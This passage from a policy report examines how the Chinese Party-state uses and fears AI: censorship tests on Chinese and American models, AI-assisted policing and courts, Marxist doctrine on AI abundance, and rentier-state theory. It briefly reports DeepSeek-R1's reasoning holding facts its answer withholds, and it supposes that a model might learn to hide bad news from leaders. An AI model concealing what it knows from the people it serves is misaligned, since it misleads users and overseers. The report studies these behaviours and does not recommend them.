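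The researchers used about 200 images, of which 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre, Falun Gong and Party leaders, and the rest were controls. They asked each model to describe each image and explain its likely context, and ran every test three times in English, in the Simplified Chinese of the mainland and in the Traditional Chinese of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Zhipu's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2, and the American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran Qwen and GLM both through their developers' services in Singapore and through American hosting companies.

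How often the models answered depended heavily on the host. Through Alibaba's service, Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with sensitive images. On an American host it answered 98% in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. GLM answered almost everything on an American host, but through its developer's service it answered nothing about Party leaders or Uyghur protests. Alibaba's service also left 15% of prompts unanswered in a control group made up mostly of foreign protests, such as Black Lives Matter marches, apparently because its filters treat protest itself as sensitive.

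When the Chinese models did answer, they often left things out. On Tiananmen, they tended to avoid words such as "crackdown" and "reform". Ernie's English description of a Falun Gong protest in London mentioned the movement's persecution, but its Simplified Chinese one told the user to resist cults.

The Great Leap Forward was a partial exception. When shown a graph of infant deaths, Qwen wrote in English that forced collectivisation and unrealistic quotas had killed millions. In Simplified Chinese it still described a catastrophe for children, but emphasised famine and medical shortages more than policy. Censors seem to worry more about movements that still exist than about a famine that ended over 60 years ago, which fits the security motive.

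The test has some weaknesses. The researchers told each model its name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models more cautious than they are with ordinary users. DeepSeek VL2 was a small model and may simply not have recognised what was in the pictures. The American models weren't completely open either. GPT-5 described Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, only as a man in formal clothes, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules.

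Studies of text have found similar refusals and omissions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning the model writes first. On nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the question than the answer did. Reasoning is usually longer than an answer, so some gap would appear on harmless topics too. But Ryan and colleagues also found models writing in their reasoning that they should be careful or follow content guidelines. The facts are often still in the model, but training has taught it to withhold them.

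### Police, courts and prisons

Police in China used AI to watch people long before chatbots existed. Face recognition and phone tracking helped police find people who had joined the 2022 protests against zero-COVID, including some who had covered their faces. Officers visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

Newer systems try to combine all this data. Shanghai's Pudong district opened a "City Brain" in 2018 that monitors 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish disposal. By 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 one of the district's towns ordered a platform that would spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, without specifying what kind of crowd. Baidu won the contract to build it. The city of Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its own City Brain in February 2025, and many local police forces announced similar plans that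 year, often to predict risks and dispatch officers.

Shanghai's prosecutors have a system that compiles and reviews evidence and can recommend a sentence. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court ordered every court to have a competent AI system by 2025, but said AI would assist judges and never make rulings. Some prisons use software that tries to detect inmates' emotions from their faces. In Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, the ASPI report's lead author, Fergus Ryan, warns that such software could flag people for their state of mind.

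Sentencing software might make ordinary cases fairer, because two people who commit the same theft in different cities would be more likely to get the same sentence. But defence lawyers can't examine the model. Ryan and colleagues also caution that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what these systems can do, and that the police are still in the early stages of using generative AI.

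Democracies have built systems with some of the same features. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared the Xinjiang police platform with five other systems: American number-plate cameras, British face-recognition vans, Dutch software for checking welfare claims, Israel's Lavender targeting system and Russia's Sfera surveillance system. They traced each one through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use. They found that democracies and autocracies both had systems that gave police access to records collected for other purposes, encoded traits that identify vulnerable groups, or relied on human checks that users ignored. They had expected large differences between types of regime.

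The study covers only six systems, which the researchers chose partly because enough public information about them existed in English, so it can't show how common these features are. The same feature can also have very different consequences. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare software after finding bias in a pilot, but nobody in Xinjiang could have made the authorities abandon their system. The study's more worrying implication is that an authoritarian leader in a democracy would find systems with these features already built.

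### Censors who still need people

AI now does much of the censorship of the Chinese internet. The law requires companies to police what their users post, which has created a market for censorship software. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller firms software that can find and delete banned material within seconds.

Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgements. Users get around filters with jokes and allusions, and reviewers train the software to recognise each new one. When someone asked Baidu's Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a reference to Winnie the Pooh and therefore to Xi, the chatbot ended the conversation at once.

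Models are getting much better at understanding jokes, so companies will probably need far fewer reviewers. They will still need someone to tell the software when the rules change. A general praised by state media on Monday may be under investigation by Friday, and a model could not infer that from Monday's news, however skilled it was with language. But a few officials could supply these updates for the whole country.

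### A tool and a threat

State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an unusually detailed account of the Party's worries about AI on 13 September 2026. It appeared in the internet regulator's magazine. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI a strategic technology and wants to mobilise resources nationwide to develop it. Chen's article then lists six risks, in this order:

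- "Hostile forces" can use AI to mass-produce political rumours and stir up conflict.
- AI makes hacking cheap and automatic. He cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- Foreign spies can use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign AI products.
- Countries that lead in AI restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security.
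- AI is developing faster than laws, ethical rules and government can adapt.
- AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

According to Chen, more than 500 million people in China use AI. Censors can read a newspaper before it goes to print, but they can't read a chatbot's answers in advance because it writes new ones for every user. This helps explain why a government with such strong control of the media would still put political security first.

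Chen's proposals in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) include a national platform for monitoring AI risks, stronger security reviews, specific laws, and more research on chips and software. He did not mention American AI companies' calls at the time to slow AI development, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Halter (2026) observes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that Chinese leaders have generally said little about runaway AI and worry more about losing political control.

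The Party also wants AI to persuade people. In June 2026 Xinhuanet, a company owned by the state news agency Xinhua, said in a filing to the Shanghai stock exchange that it would spend more than 1.1 billion yuan (about US$162 million) on an AI agent called Xinhua Yudian. The filing described it as an agent for studying, researching and spreading Xi Jinping Thought, according to a report that month by the Thai news agency InfoQuest. Xinhua launched the agent on 26 June. It can teach political theory, recommend news, check facts and draft articles.

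The project fits the conformity motive better than the security motive, since suppressing dissent doesn't require anyone to study Xi's ideas. But it may not produce much real belief. An official who has to write an essay on Xi's thought can now ask the agent to draft it and may learn less than before.

The political scientist Victor Shih draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Party's fear. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that leaders so preoccupied with staying in power would watch advanced AI closely by placing people in government agencies and private companies. If so, the Party might stop a dangerous project earlier than an American government reluctant to interfere with private firms.

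Shih is probably right that the Party would act quickly against an AI system it saw as a rival. It has real power over companies and needs no new law to use it. But Chen's six risks mostly concern what people might do with AI. They do not include an AI system escaping human control, although a government-backed safety framework of September 2025 covered that risk. Leaders who mainly fear human enemies may respond by monitoring users and building faster. In the first half of 2026 Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington had allowed their sale, which shows that it will accept slower progress for other goals, though in that case the goal was self-reliance in chips rather than safety.

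The monitors might also keep quiet about a dangerous model, because reporting it would mean telling their superiors that a favoured national project had gone wrong. Officials who told Mao the same about the Great Leap lost their jobs.

### Advice for the rulers

A model trained to avoid certain truths could give Party leaders bad advice, for example by praising a failing policy. The simplest solution is to keep a censored version for the public and an uncensored one for officials. The 2023 measures allow this, and the Party already gives senior officials frank reports that it hides from the public. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning suggests that an uncensored version would not be hard to make, because much of the sensitive information survives training. The model is also a small, real example of the AI that Althaus and co-authors imagined, which reasons accurately but displays conformity.

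Even if leaders kept an uncensored version for themselves, its information could be incomplete or distorted. If developers leave whole websites out of the training data because 5% of the content is unacceptable, later models may never learn some of what those sites contained. Leaders also depend on reports from local officials. If thousands of county officials use a censored assistant to write those reports, an uncensored model in Beijing would start from distorted information. It could correct some of this by checking satellite images or electricity use, but these reveal much less about what people think.

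The harder problem may be political, because someone would have to commission a model that is free to say Xi is wrong, and then defend its answers. Technical questions are politically safer, so a censored model would probably advise the Party well on chip design or epidemics, and worst on the Party's own mistakes. A much more capable model might also infer from its training that its users don't want bad news, and start withholding it on other subjects. There is little evidence so far that Chinese models do this.

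### Can censorship survive open weights?

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's filters. ASPI's results for GLM show how much difference this makes. Qwen still refused questions in Chinese when run on an American host, which shows that some censorship remains in the weights, but people can remove it with further training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

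Outside China, censorship in open models lasts mainly because most users don't notice it or don't bother to remove it. It could still influence many people, since an omission is much harder to notice than a refusal.

Removing the censorship is riskier inside China. A company that offered an uncensored model to the public would break the 2023 measures. The standard also requires models that run on phones and other devices to check their output against keyword lists and keep logs. A skilled user can run a modified model at home, but only one small enough for a home computer. If the most capable systems continue to need large data centres, they will be much easier for the state to control.

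The Party could also tell companies to stop publishing model weights. It now has good reasons not to, because open models win Chinese companies users around the world and help them compete with richer American rivals. If no rivals were left, those reasons would disappear, and so would the foreign hosts and developers who now remove censorship from the models.

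## What Party doctrine says about abundance

Party doctrine has always predicted an age of plenty, in which people work as they are able and take what they need. If the Party's leaders take this seriously, they should want to share the wealth that transformative AI creates and eventually give up power. They still promise plenty but have postponed it by centuries, and they say very little about giving up power.

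### Marx's two stages

Karl Marx set out the idea in 1875 in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his comments on a German workers' party's draft programme. Marx expected communism to come in two stages. In the first, which Lenin later called socialism, society owns the land and factories in common and pays people according to their work. Society first sets aside part of its output for new machinery, insurance, administration, schools, health care and people who cannot work. Workers receive certificates for their hours, minus a deduction for these funds. If someone works 40 hours and the deduction is 10, the certificate buys goods that took 30 hours to make.

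Marx thought this was an advance on capitalism but still unfair. A strong worker earns more than a weak one, and a parent of four is poorer than a single person on the same pay. Only in a "higher phase" could society give to each "according to his needs". Marx attached three conditions to it:

- People are no longer confined to one narrow kind of job, and the divide between mental and physical work has gone.
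- People want to work for its own sake as well as to earn a living.
- Production has grown, along with people's abilities, until wealth is abundant.

AI could make wealth abundant fairly quickly. It could also free people from narrow jobs, but would not necessarily give them anything better to do. Finding something better may even become harder if machines do most things better than people can.

Payment according to work, the rule for the first stage, would break down if machines did nearly all the work. Most people would earn almost nothing and would depend on the fund for those who cannot work. Marx also held that ownership of the means of production determines how goods are distributed. On that view, who controls the AI matters more than what they say about fairness.

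### From "no longer remote" to dozens of generations

In 1958 the Party's leaders believed the higher stage of communism was close. A Central Committee resolution of 29 August, printed in Foreign Languages Press' *People's Communes in China* (1958), described communism in China as "no longer a remote future event". It predicted that the communes would pass into the ownership of the whole people in three to six years, or somewhat longer in places. After "a number of years" more, output, education and "communist consciousness" would have risen far enough for distribution by need. An editorial in the same booklet said the communes' supply of grain to their members showed the "sprouts of communism". A CIA study of the period quotes Liu Shaoqi, then Mao's deputy, telling people they would realise communism "very soon".

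The resolution relied on false reports that harvests had doubled or even grown tenfold, and famine followed. Nobody in the leadership has since announced that communism is near.

In 1987 the Party adopted the opposite position. At its congress that October, its leader Zhao Ziyang said that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a hundred years from the 1950s. China had become socialist while still poor, so it first had to develop its economy as other countries had done under capitalism. This gave the Party a Marxist justification for the markets, private employers and unequal incomes it had already allowed.

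The constitution of the Communist Party of China (2023), last revised in October 2022, calls communism the Party's "highest ideal and ultimate goal", but says people can realise it only once socialist society is "fully developed and highly advanced". It says China is still in the primary stage of socialism, which will take "over a century". During this stage, payment according to work is the main rule, other kinds of income are allowed, and some people may get rich first.

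Xi defends the goal of communism more insistently than his recent predecessors did. In a January 2013 speech, officially published in English as *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi, 2024), he criticised officials who thought communism was an illusion, but also told them not to expect it soon. He quoted Deng Xiaoping's estimate that consolidating socialism would take a dozen generations or even several dozen (two dozen would be about 600 years), and remarked that only seventy-odd generations had passed since Confucius.

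Xi then said that officials' belief in communism can be judged by whether they serve the people, work hard, stay honest and put up with hardship. None of these tests concerns how much the state gives to the poor. In this speech, Xi uses belief in communism mainly to discipline officials, and he blames the Soviet collapse partly on the loss of that belief. The translator's introduction to Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) says that Xi asserts, more than he proves, that China's present system follows from Marx.

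The timetable for the higher stage depends on how developed China is, so AI might shorten it by compressing centuries of development into decades. But only the Party's leaders could decide that China was developed enough and announce that the higher stage had arrived.

### Common prosperity and "welfarism"

For the nearer future, the Party promises "common prosperity", its programme for narrowing inequality. In an August 2021 speech, *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, Xi (2022) set the target of basically achieving it by mid-century, with gaps in income and consumption narrowed to an "appropriate range", which he did not define. He wanted higher pensions, better public services, tighter control of very high incomes and more giving by the rich, but he ruled out "rigid egalitarianism".

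He also ruled out a generous welfare state. China could not yet afford one, he said, and even when it was richer it must "steer clear of the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". He said prosperity should come from hard work, and young people should not be drawn to "lying flat", a Chinese expression for opting out of the struggle to get ahead.

Transformative AI would undermine the economic part of this argument. Welfare that discourages work harms an economy that needs workers, but it does much less harm when machines can replace them. Xi may not have had such an economy in mind, and he or a successor could drop the warning. But he also seems to value work as a source of good character, and people who feel that way might dislike paying others to be idle however rich the country was.

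The speech contains both motives that this report tries to separate. Xi said that common prosperity would strengthen the foundations of the Party's long-term rule and protect social stability, which is a security motive for sharing wealth. He also wanted prosperity "in a non-material sense", meaning more education in patriotism, collectivism and the core socialist values. Nothing in the speech suggests that people would need this education less as they got richer.

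### Pensions and household income

The pension for people without a formal urban job, most of them farmers, is a good test of these promises. The recipients are old and poor, so concerns about idleness hardly apply. In March 2026 the government raised the minimum by 20 yuan a month, to 163 yuan (about US$24). Pekingnology's *Investing in people, in Rmb20 instalments* (2026) reports that about 180 million people receive this pension. They got an average of 287 yuan a month in 2025, including local supplements and personal savings. Retired urban employees got 3,498 yuan, about twelve times as much.

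Members of the legislature, who usually praise the government's plans, complained. One of them, Bi Lixia, told the South China Morning Post that living on just over 100 yuan a month was "really, really difficult" and asked for a minimum of 400 yuan for rural people aged 70 or over. Others wanted 1,000 yuan by 2030. If the minimum rises by 20 yuan a year, it will reach 1,000 yuan in about 2068.

The increase costs roughly 43 billion yuan a year, slightly more than the central government added to its science spending in 2026, judging by the figures in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Li Qiang's Work Report & 2026 Budgets Report* (2026). Raising the minimum to 1,000 yuan would cost at most another 1.8 trillion yuan a year, or about 1.3% of China's GDP. That is a lot of money, but a government that regarded it as a priority could find it. According to Pekingnology's *China’s Farmers’ Pensions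 and the Politics of Waiting* (2026), neither the 2026 work report nor the new five-year plan points to a substantial rise.

Household consumption makes up about 40% of China's GDP, compared with just over half in the European Union and nearly 70% in the United States. Official figures probably understate China's consumption, for example by undervaluing housing, but not by enough to close the gap. China invests a large share of what it produces. When officials defend higher pensions, they often appeal to growth. One official quoted in China Daily wanted to raise pensions to "further boost household consumption capacity" (Wang, 2025).

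The Party's record is better on other kinds of help. The rural pension began in 2009, with a minimum of 55 yuan. Nearly all Chinese people now have basic medical insurance, and the government says it lifted almost 100 million rural people out of extreme poverty in the eight years to 2020. Pekingnology argues that Beijing will spend on things it can direct, such as hospitals or subsidies for new fridges, but is wary of giving people cash to use as they like. If that preference lasts, the Party might share AI wealth mostly as housing, medicine and services, which could make people comfortable but more dependent on officials.

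The Party has also been cautious about taxing the rich. In October 2021, two months after Xi's speech, the legislature authorised a wider trial of property taxes. The finance ministry shelved it the following March, as the housing market fell.

### Chinese Marxists on AI

Several Chinese writers think AI strengthens the case for socialism. Tsinghua law professor Feng Xiang argued in 2018 that people tolerate markets because industry gives most of them jobs. If robots took those jobs and private companies kept the profits, he argued, the state would have to step in. Feng wanted the state to own the core AI systems, partly because in private hands they would be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He also thought AI could process enough information to make a planned economy work at last and let China reach "true communist aspirations".

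Feng answers one old objection to planning, that no office could gather and process all the information that prices convey. The famine exposed a different problem, that officials may punish the people who supply the information. Owning the machines also doesn't guarantee that the state will choose to share what they produce.

Yang's *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives* describes a way to do that. It is one of several articles on AI that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institute, has published on its Marxism website in 2026. Yang thinks capitalist countries will struggle to pay for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They would have to raise taxes, which would lead companies to automate further to protect their profits. More people would then lose their jobs, and taxes would have to rise again. Yang thinks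 China could pay for a basic income largely from the profits of state-owned companies. The Party could also order every employer to shorten the working day if unemployment rose.

Yang has to reconcile his support for a basic income with Xi's warning about welfare. He predicts that a basic income would encourage idleness under capitalism, where it is "social welfare", but not in China, where it would be "capital returns" to citizens as owners of state companies. The difference is partly in the name, since someone who receives 3,000 yuan a month has the same reasons to work or not, whatever the payment is called. But Yang's argument shows how easily a Party theorist could defend a basic income if the leaders wanted one.

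State companies and other state holdings paid about 680 billion yuan into the state capital budget in 2024. Shared equally, that would be only about 40 yuan per person per month. AI could make profits vastly larger, but private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek build most of China's best models, so the state would have to tax them or take them over to collect those profits. The government could already use state capital to raise the average rural pension to about 600 yuan, roughly the rural subsistence allowance, as an economist quoted in Yicai Global's *China Reaffirms Plans to Increase Basic Pension* has proposed.

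Yang's confidence about working hours is also hard to reconcile with experience. Chinese law already limits the normal working week to 44 hours, but employees of enterprises work about 49 on average, according to official surveys.

*Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, by Lan on the same website, focuses more on what AI is for. Lan takes from Marx the standard that technology should give people more freedom of choice and let them develop all their abilities. A critic could apply that standard to police software as easily as to an American employer, but Lan blames the misuse of technology on private property and the pursuit of profit.

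Academic interest in these ideas may be growing. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, reports in *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (Pearls and Irritations) that AI has given Chinese Marxist economists "a mighty boost". They start from Marx's claim that only human labour creates economic value, and argue that if AI removes nearly all the labour from making things, goods will become extremely cheap and profits will disappear. Capitalists would resist this, they argue, but a state with longer-term aims could complete the automation and hand out the goods.

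Varoufakis doesn't name the economists, and two years earlier a professor in a leading department had told him that only "a tiny minority" of colleagues took Marx seriously. The theory also leaves out scarce things other than labour, such as land, electricity and chips, and whoever controlled those could still charge a great deal for them.

### Workers replaced by AI

Chinese authorities have given more immediate help to people who lose their jobs to AI, by publicising cases that such workers won. In December 2025 Beijing's labour officials publicised the case of a map-data worker whose employer had automated the work. Just before May Day 2026, a Hangzhou court did the same for an employee who checked the output of AI models. The company decided that AI could do the checking, offered the employee a different post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed the employee for refusing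 it.

The cases depended on a rule that lets an employer end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out. The employers said AI was such a change. The arbitrators in Beijing and the judges in Hangzhou disagreed, because a company chooses to adopt AI and should not make its staff bear the consequences of that choice.

These decisions protect workers less than some headlines suggested. They do not formally bind other courts, and an employer can still retrain people, move them to a reasonable alternative job or negotiate their departure. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully usually owes two months' pay for each year of service, or about six months' pay after three years. A company with good enough AI would often find paying that worthwhile. The rulings also do not help graduates whom no company hires.

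Still, officials chose to publicise the cases while the government was urging companies to adopt AI faster. They evidently want people to stay in work, which fits their fear of unrest and Xi's belief in hard work. If AI could do almost every job, a Party with these priorities might rather keep people in unnecessary jobs than pay them to stay at home.

### Does doctrine bind the Party?

Doctrine arguably commits the Party to sharing AI wealth widely. Xi has staked part of his reputation on common prosperity, and Gong notes in *Solidly Promoting Common Prosperity for All People* that Xi stressed it again when presenting the plan for 2026 to 2030. A leader who let hundreds of millions of people fall into poverty beside fully automated factories would contradict what every Chinese student learns in politics class. No comparable doctrine obliges an American president to share wealth widely.

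But the commitment specifies no amount, and no citizen can enforce it. The leaders can say that China is still in the primary stage of socialism, or that larger payments would encourage idleness. People who demand that the Party follow Marx risk the treatment the Marxist students received in 2018. Doctrine makes a basic minimum for everyone more likely, but it gives little indication of whether ordinary people would get a tenth of the new wealth or most of it.

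The other inference is that the leadership changes doctrine to suit its needs, as it usually has on economic questions. The Party abolished private business in the 1950s, allowed it again after 1978, and changed its constitution in 2002 so that business owners could join. It also kept communism as its goal while changing its estimate of when communism would arrive from a few years to many generations.

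The leaders do sometimes believe some of the doctrine. In 1958, their faith that communism was close helped bring on the Great Leap Forward. Xi has continued to dislike welfare through years of many economists telling him that households needed more money to spend. The Party has been least flexible about its own leadership, which it has upheld in every version of the doctrine since 1949. Doctrine is therefore better evidence about who would control AI wealth than about who would receive it.

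### A party that was meant to fade away

Marx and Engels expected the state to be temporary. Engels wrote in 1875 that it was only a means of holding down enemies by force, and would "dissolve of itself and disappear" under socialism. In *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship* (1949), Mao applied this to the Party as well. He wrote that a party, like a man, grows old and dies, and that communists were working to create the conditions for their own party's extinction. To those who asked whether he wanted to abolish state power, he replied, "Yes, we do, but not right now". His reasons for waiting were that imperialism still existed abroad and that reactionaries and classes still existed in China. The resolution of August 1958 predicted that under communism the state would defend the country but "play no role internally".

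Today's Party constitution still names communism as the Party's goal, but it does not mention the Party or the state fading away. It says that class struggle will continue for a long time and could even grow sharper. Party theorists now discuss what kind of "long-term governing Marxist party" to build, a phrase that appears in a commentary by the academy's Marxism Research Network on Xi's 2013 speech.

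A Party that controlled the world and its AI could remove all three of Mao's reasons for waiting. It would have no foreign enemies and no opponents at home able to threaten it, and it could abolish classes by giving everyone an equal share of what the machines produced. By Mao's argument, it should then start to dissolve its police, courts and army, and finally itself.

The Party's leaders would have some Marxist grounds for staying in power. Marx left open which public functions would survive under communism, so they could describe running the AI systems as administration rather than class rule. They could also say that hostile ideas had outlived the hostile classes, much as Mao did in the 1960s. Varoufakis asks whether the Chinese state would "wither away eagerly" or produce an elite that used AI to enrich itself. Since 1949 the Party has repeatedly revised its account of when communism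 will come, but it has never set a date or a procedure for giving up power.

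## Whether wealth that needs no workers would soften or harden the regime

Every government so far has needed large numbers of people to grow food, pay taxes and fight. AI that does most human work could free the Party from that need, and could also protect it from anyone who wanted to overthrow it. People who expect the regime to harden think that rulers treat people well mainly because they need them, while people who expect it to soften think that rulers mistreat people mainly because they fear them. Both may be right, in which case AI would remove one reason the Party has to treat people well and one reason it has to mistreat them.

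### Rulers who need nobody

The hardening argument grew out of research on oil. A rentier state lives on income from a resource and not on taxing its people's work. In the usual definition, by the economist Hazem Beblawi, foreigners pay this income directly to the state, and only a few people help to produce it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes three ways in which oil could keep such a state authoritarian:

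- **The rentier effect.** The government taxes people lightly and spends freely on them, so they have less reason to demand a say.
- **The repression effect.** The government can afford more police and soldiers.
- **The modernization effect.** Incomes rise without the social and cultural changes, such as more schooling and specialised work, that tend to produce democracy.

Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Ross found at least some support for all three. The idea that taxation leads to representation comes mainly from early modern England and France. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, saw little sign of it in that region, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

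In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this theory to AI and called the result the "intelligence curse". They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their power. A state that got its income from AI would have no financial reason to run good schools. Drago and Laine expect the curse to be worse than oil's. Oil runs out, so oil states have some reason to prepare for a time when they will need their people's work. They also still need human soldiers and clerks.

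Rulers need people to carry out repression, too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this limits today's autocracies, because people are often unwilling to be as cruel as their orders require. He imagines armed drones following every citizen, and a model that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Amodei worries most about the Party using such tools, but also about democracies and AI companies like his own.

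Two events in 1989 partly support the argument. In Romania in December, the army changed sides within days of the first shootings, and the regime fell. In Beijing in May, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, other officers led his troops into the city, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Xu's refusal did not prevent the massacre, but a ruler who orders troops against protesters cannot be sure how many will refuse, and autonomous weapons would remove that doubt.

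### A regime with nothing to fear

The case for expecting a softer regime rests on Delaney's argument that a government could tolerate most dissent short of violent rebellion if everyone knew it was impossible to overthrow. This shared knowledge matters because rulers often punish harmless critics to discourage others. People who see one protest go unpunished may decide that the regime is weak and join the next, but nobody would see weakness in an unpunished protest if nobody believed that a protest could succeed.

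History supports Delaney's own doubt about whether entrenched regimes relax. In late 1952 Stalin had nuclear weapons and faced no organised opposition, yet he still had his physician arrested. But no past ruler has been certain of staying in power, so history can't fully settle the question. Delaney's other doubt, about whether speech that cannot change anything is worth much, seems too pessimistic about private life. A novelist or a gay couple could gain a great deal from being left alone, even under a government they could never remove.

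### A simple model of repression

The two arguments fit into one simple model. Suppose a ruler is deciding whether to suppress some kind of dissent, such as street protests. The ruler does so when

**pL + v > c**

- **p** is the chance that the dissent, if tolerated, topples the regime.
- **L** is the ruler's loss if that happens.
- **v** is the value the ruler places on conformity for its own sake.
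- **c** is the cost of repression, including police wages, lost work, foreign sanctions and the risk that enforcers refuse.

The security motive is pL, and the conformity motive is v. In the following illustration the numbers are invented and L is always 1,000.

| Situation | p | v | c | pL + v | The ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2% | 0 | 10 | 20 | represses |
| AI makes dissent much less dangerous | 0.1% | 0 | 5 | 1 | tolerates |
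| AI also makes repression very cheap | 0.1% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | represses |
| No danger, but the ruler wants conformity | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | represses |

The second row shows Delaney's prediction, in which the regime is so safe that repression is no longer worth the cost. In the third row the regime is equally safe, but repression also costs less. Both p and c are a twentieth of what they were before AI, so the ruler behaves as before and represses to remove even a one-in-a-thousand risk. A ruler who represses only out of fear will become tolerant only if AI reduces the danger of dissent by a larger factor than it reduces the cost of suppressing it. Drones and surveillance software would reduce both.

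Cheap repression could also extend to things that nobody polices now. If a family's complaints over dinner have a one-in-a-million chance of starting a successful revolt, preventing them is worth only a millionth as much to the ruler as staying in power. Using police to listen to the family would cost more than that, but software on a phone might be cheap enough.

L could also change, because a ruler of the world would have more to lose than a ruler of a single country. If L rose to 20,000, a 0.1% risk would give the ruler an expected loss of 20, the same as the 2% risk did before AI.

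In the last row, safety makes no difference. The Party's conduct in Inner Mongolia suggests that v is well above zero for national identity. It is probably lower for the private opinions of adults in Hong Kong, who don't have to profess support for the Party.

The model leaves out a good deal. It treats the government as one person who acts on the danger he perceives, which may be much larger than the real danger.

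### What oil did to autocracies

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that don't depend on their people's work. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian regimes last longer. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Ross also cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Other studies link oil to less press freedom in autocracies. The evidence that oil harms existing democracies is much more mixed.

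Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They suspected that autocracy might lead countries to rely on oil, or that some other feature of these countries might explain both. So they followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that relying on oil made them more autocratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that both sides were partly right. Oil made little difference before the 1970s but has strongly inhibited democracy since about 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of it per person a year. With the threshold raised to $500, the rate was five times as high.

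Their explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil fields or forced the companies to accept contracts that favoured the state more. Rulers then began to receive the money themselves.

Studies still disagree somewhat about oil's effect on democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. On balance, oil's effect on autocracies since 1980 looks real, though clearly not universal.

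The 1970s may be the most useful part of this research for China, because private companies build most of the country's leading AI models and earn the income from them, much as foreign companies once did with oil. If AI follows the same pattern, its wealth would protect the Party most after the Party takes control of that income, which it could do more easily than most governments.

### Who receives the money

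A regime that lasts longer isn't necessarily crueller. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in 1971, and each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept most of the money.

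The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the danger each ruler faced. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, left-wing rebels held much of the province of Dhofar. He fought them and built clinics, schools and roads. Eibl and Hertog find that threats of revolt led rulers to create welfare states in most of the Gulf monarchies. Obiang faced much less pressure of this kind.

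This complicates the softening argument, because fear seems to have made the Party more generous as well as more repressive. A Party that nobody could threaten might have less reason to jail its critics, but also less reason to raise farmers' pensions. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who shares wealth only out of fear can stop once the fear is gone.

Norway avoided the problem. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, and by early 2025 it had saved about $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Norwegians can vote out a government that misuses the fund, but people in China would have no such protection when AI began to make the country rich.

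Wealth that needs no workers is less likely to cause mass poverty than Drago and Laine suggest, because a very rich state could support everyone with a small share of its income. Chinese households had an average disposable income of about 41,000 yuan (US$5,700) per person in 2024. Paying that much to everyone would take about 43% of China's present GDP, but only about 4% if AI made the economy ten times larger. A leadership that cared even slightly about ordinary people, or wanted to be admired, might well pay it, though Xi's warning against "welfarism" is a reason for doubt.

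### Saudi Arabia's mixture

Saudi Arabia shows that a regime can soften and harden at once. In April 2016 the government took away the religious police's power to arrest people. Cinemas reopened in 2018 after 35 years, and women began to drive that June. In 2019 the government let women over 21 travel abroad without a male guardian's permission. Daily life for many Saudis, especially women, changed more in these few years than it had in decades.

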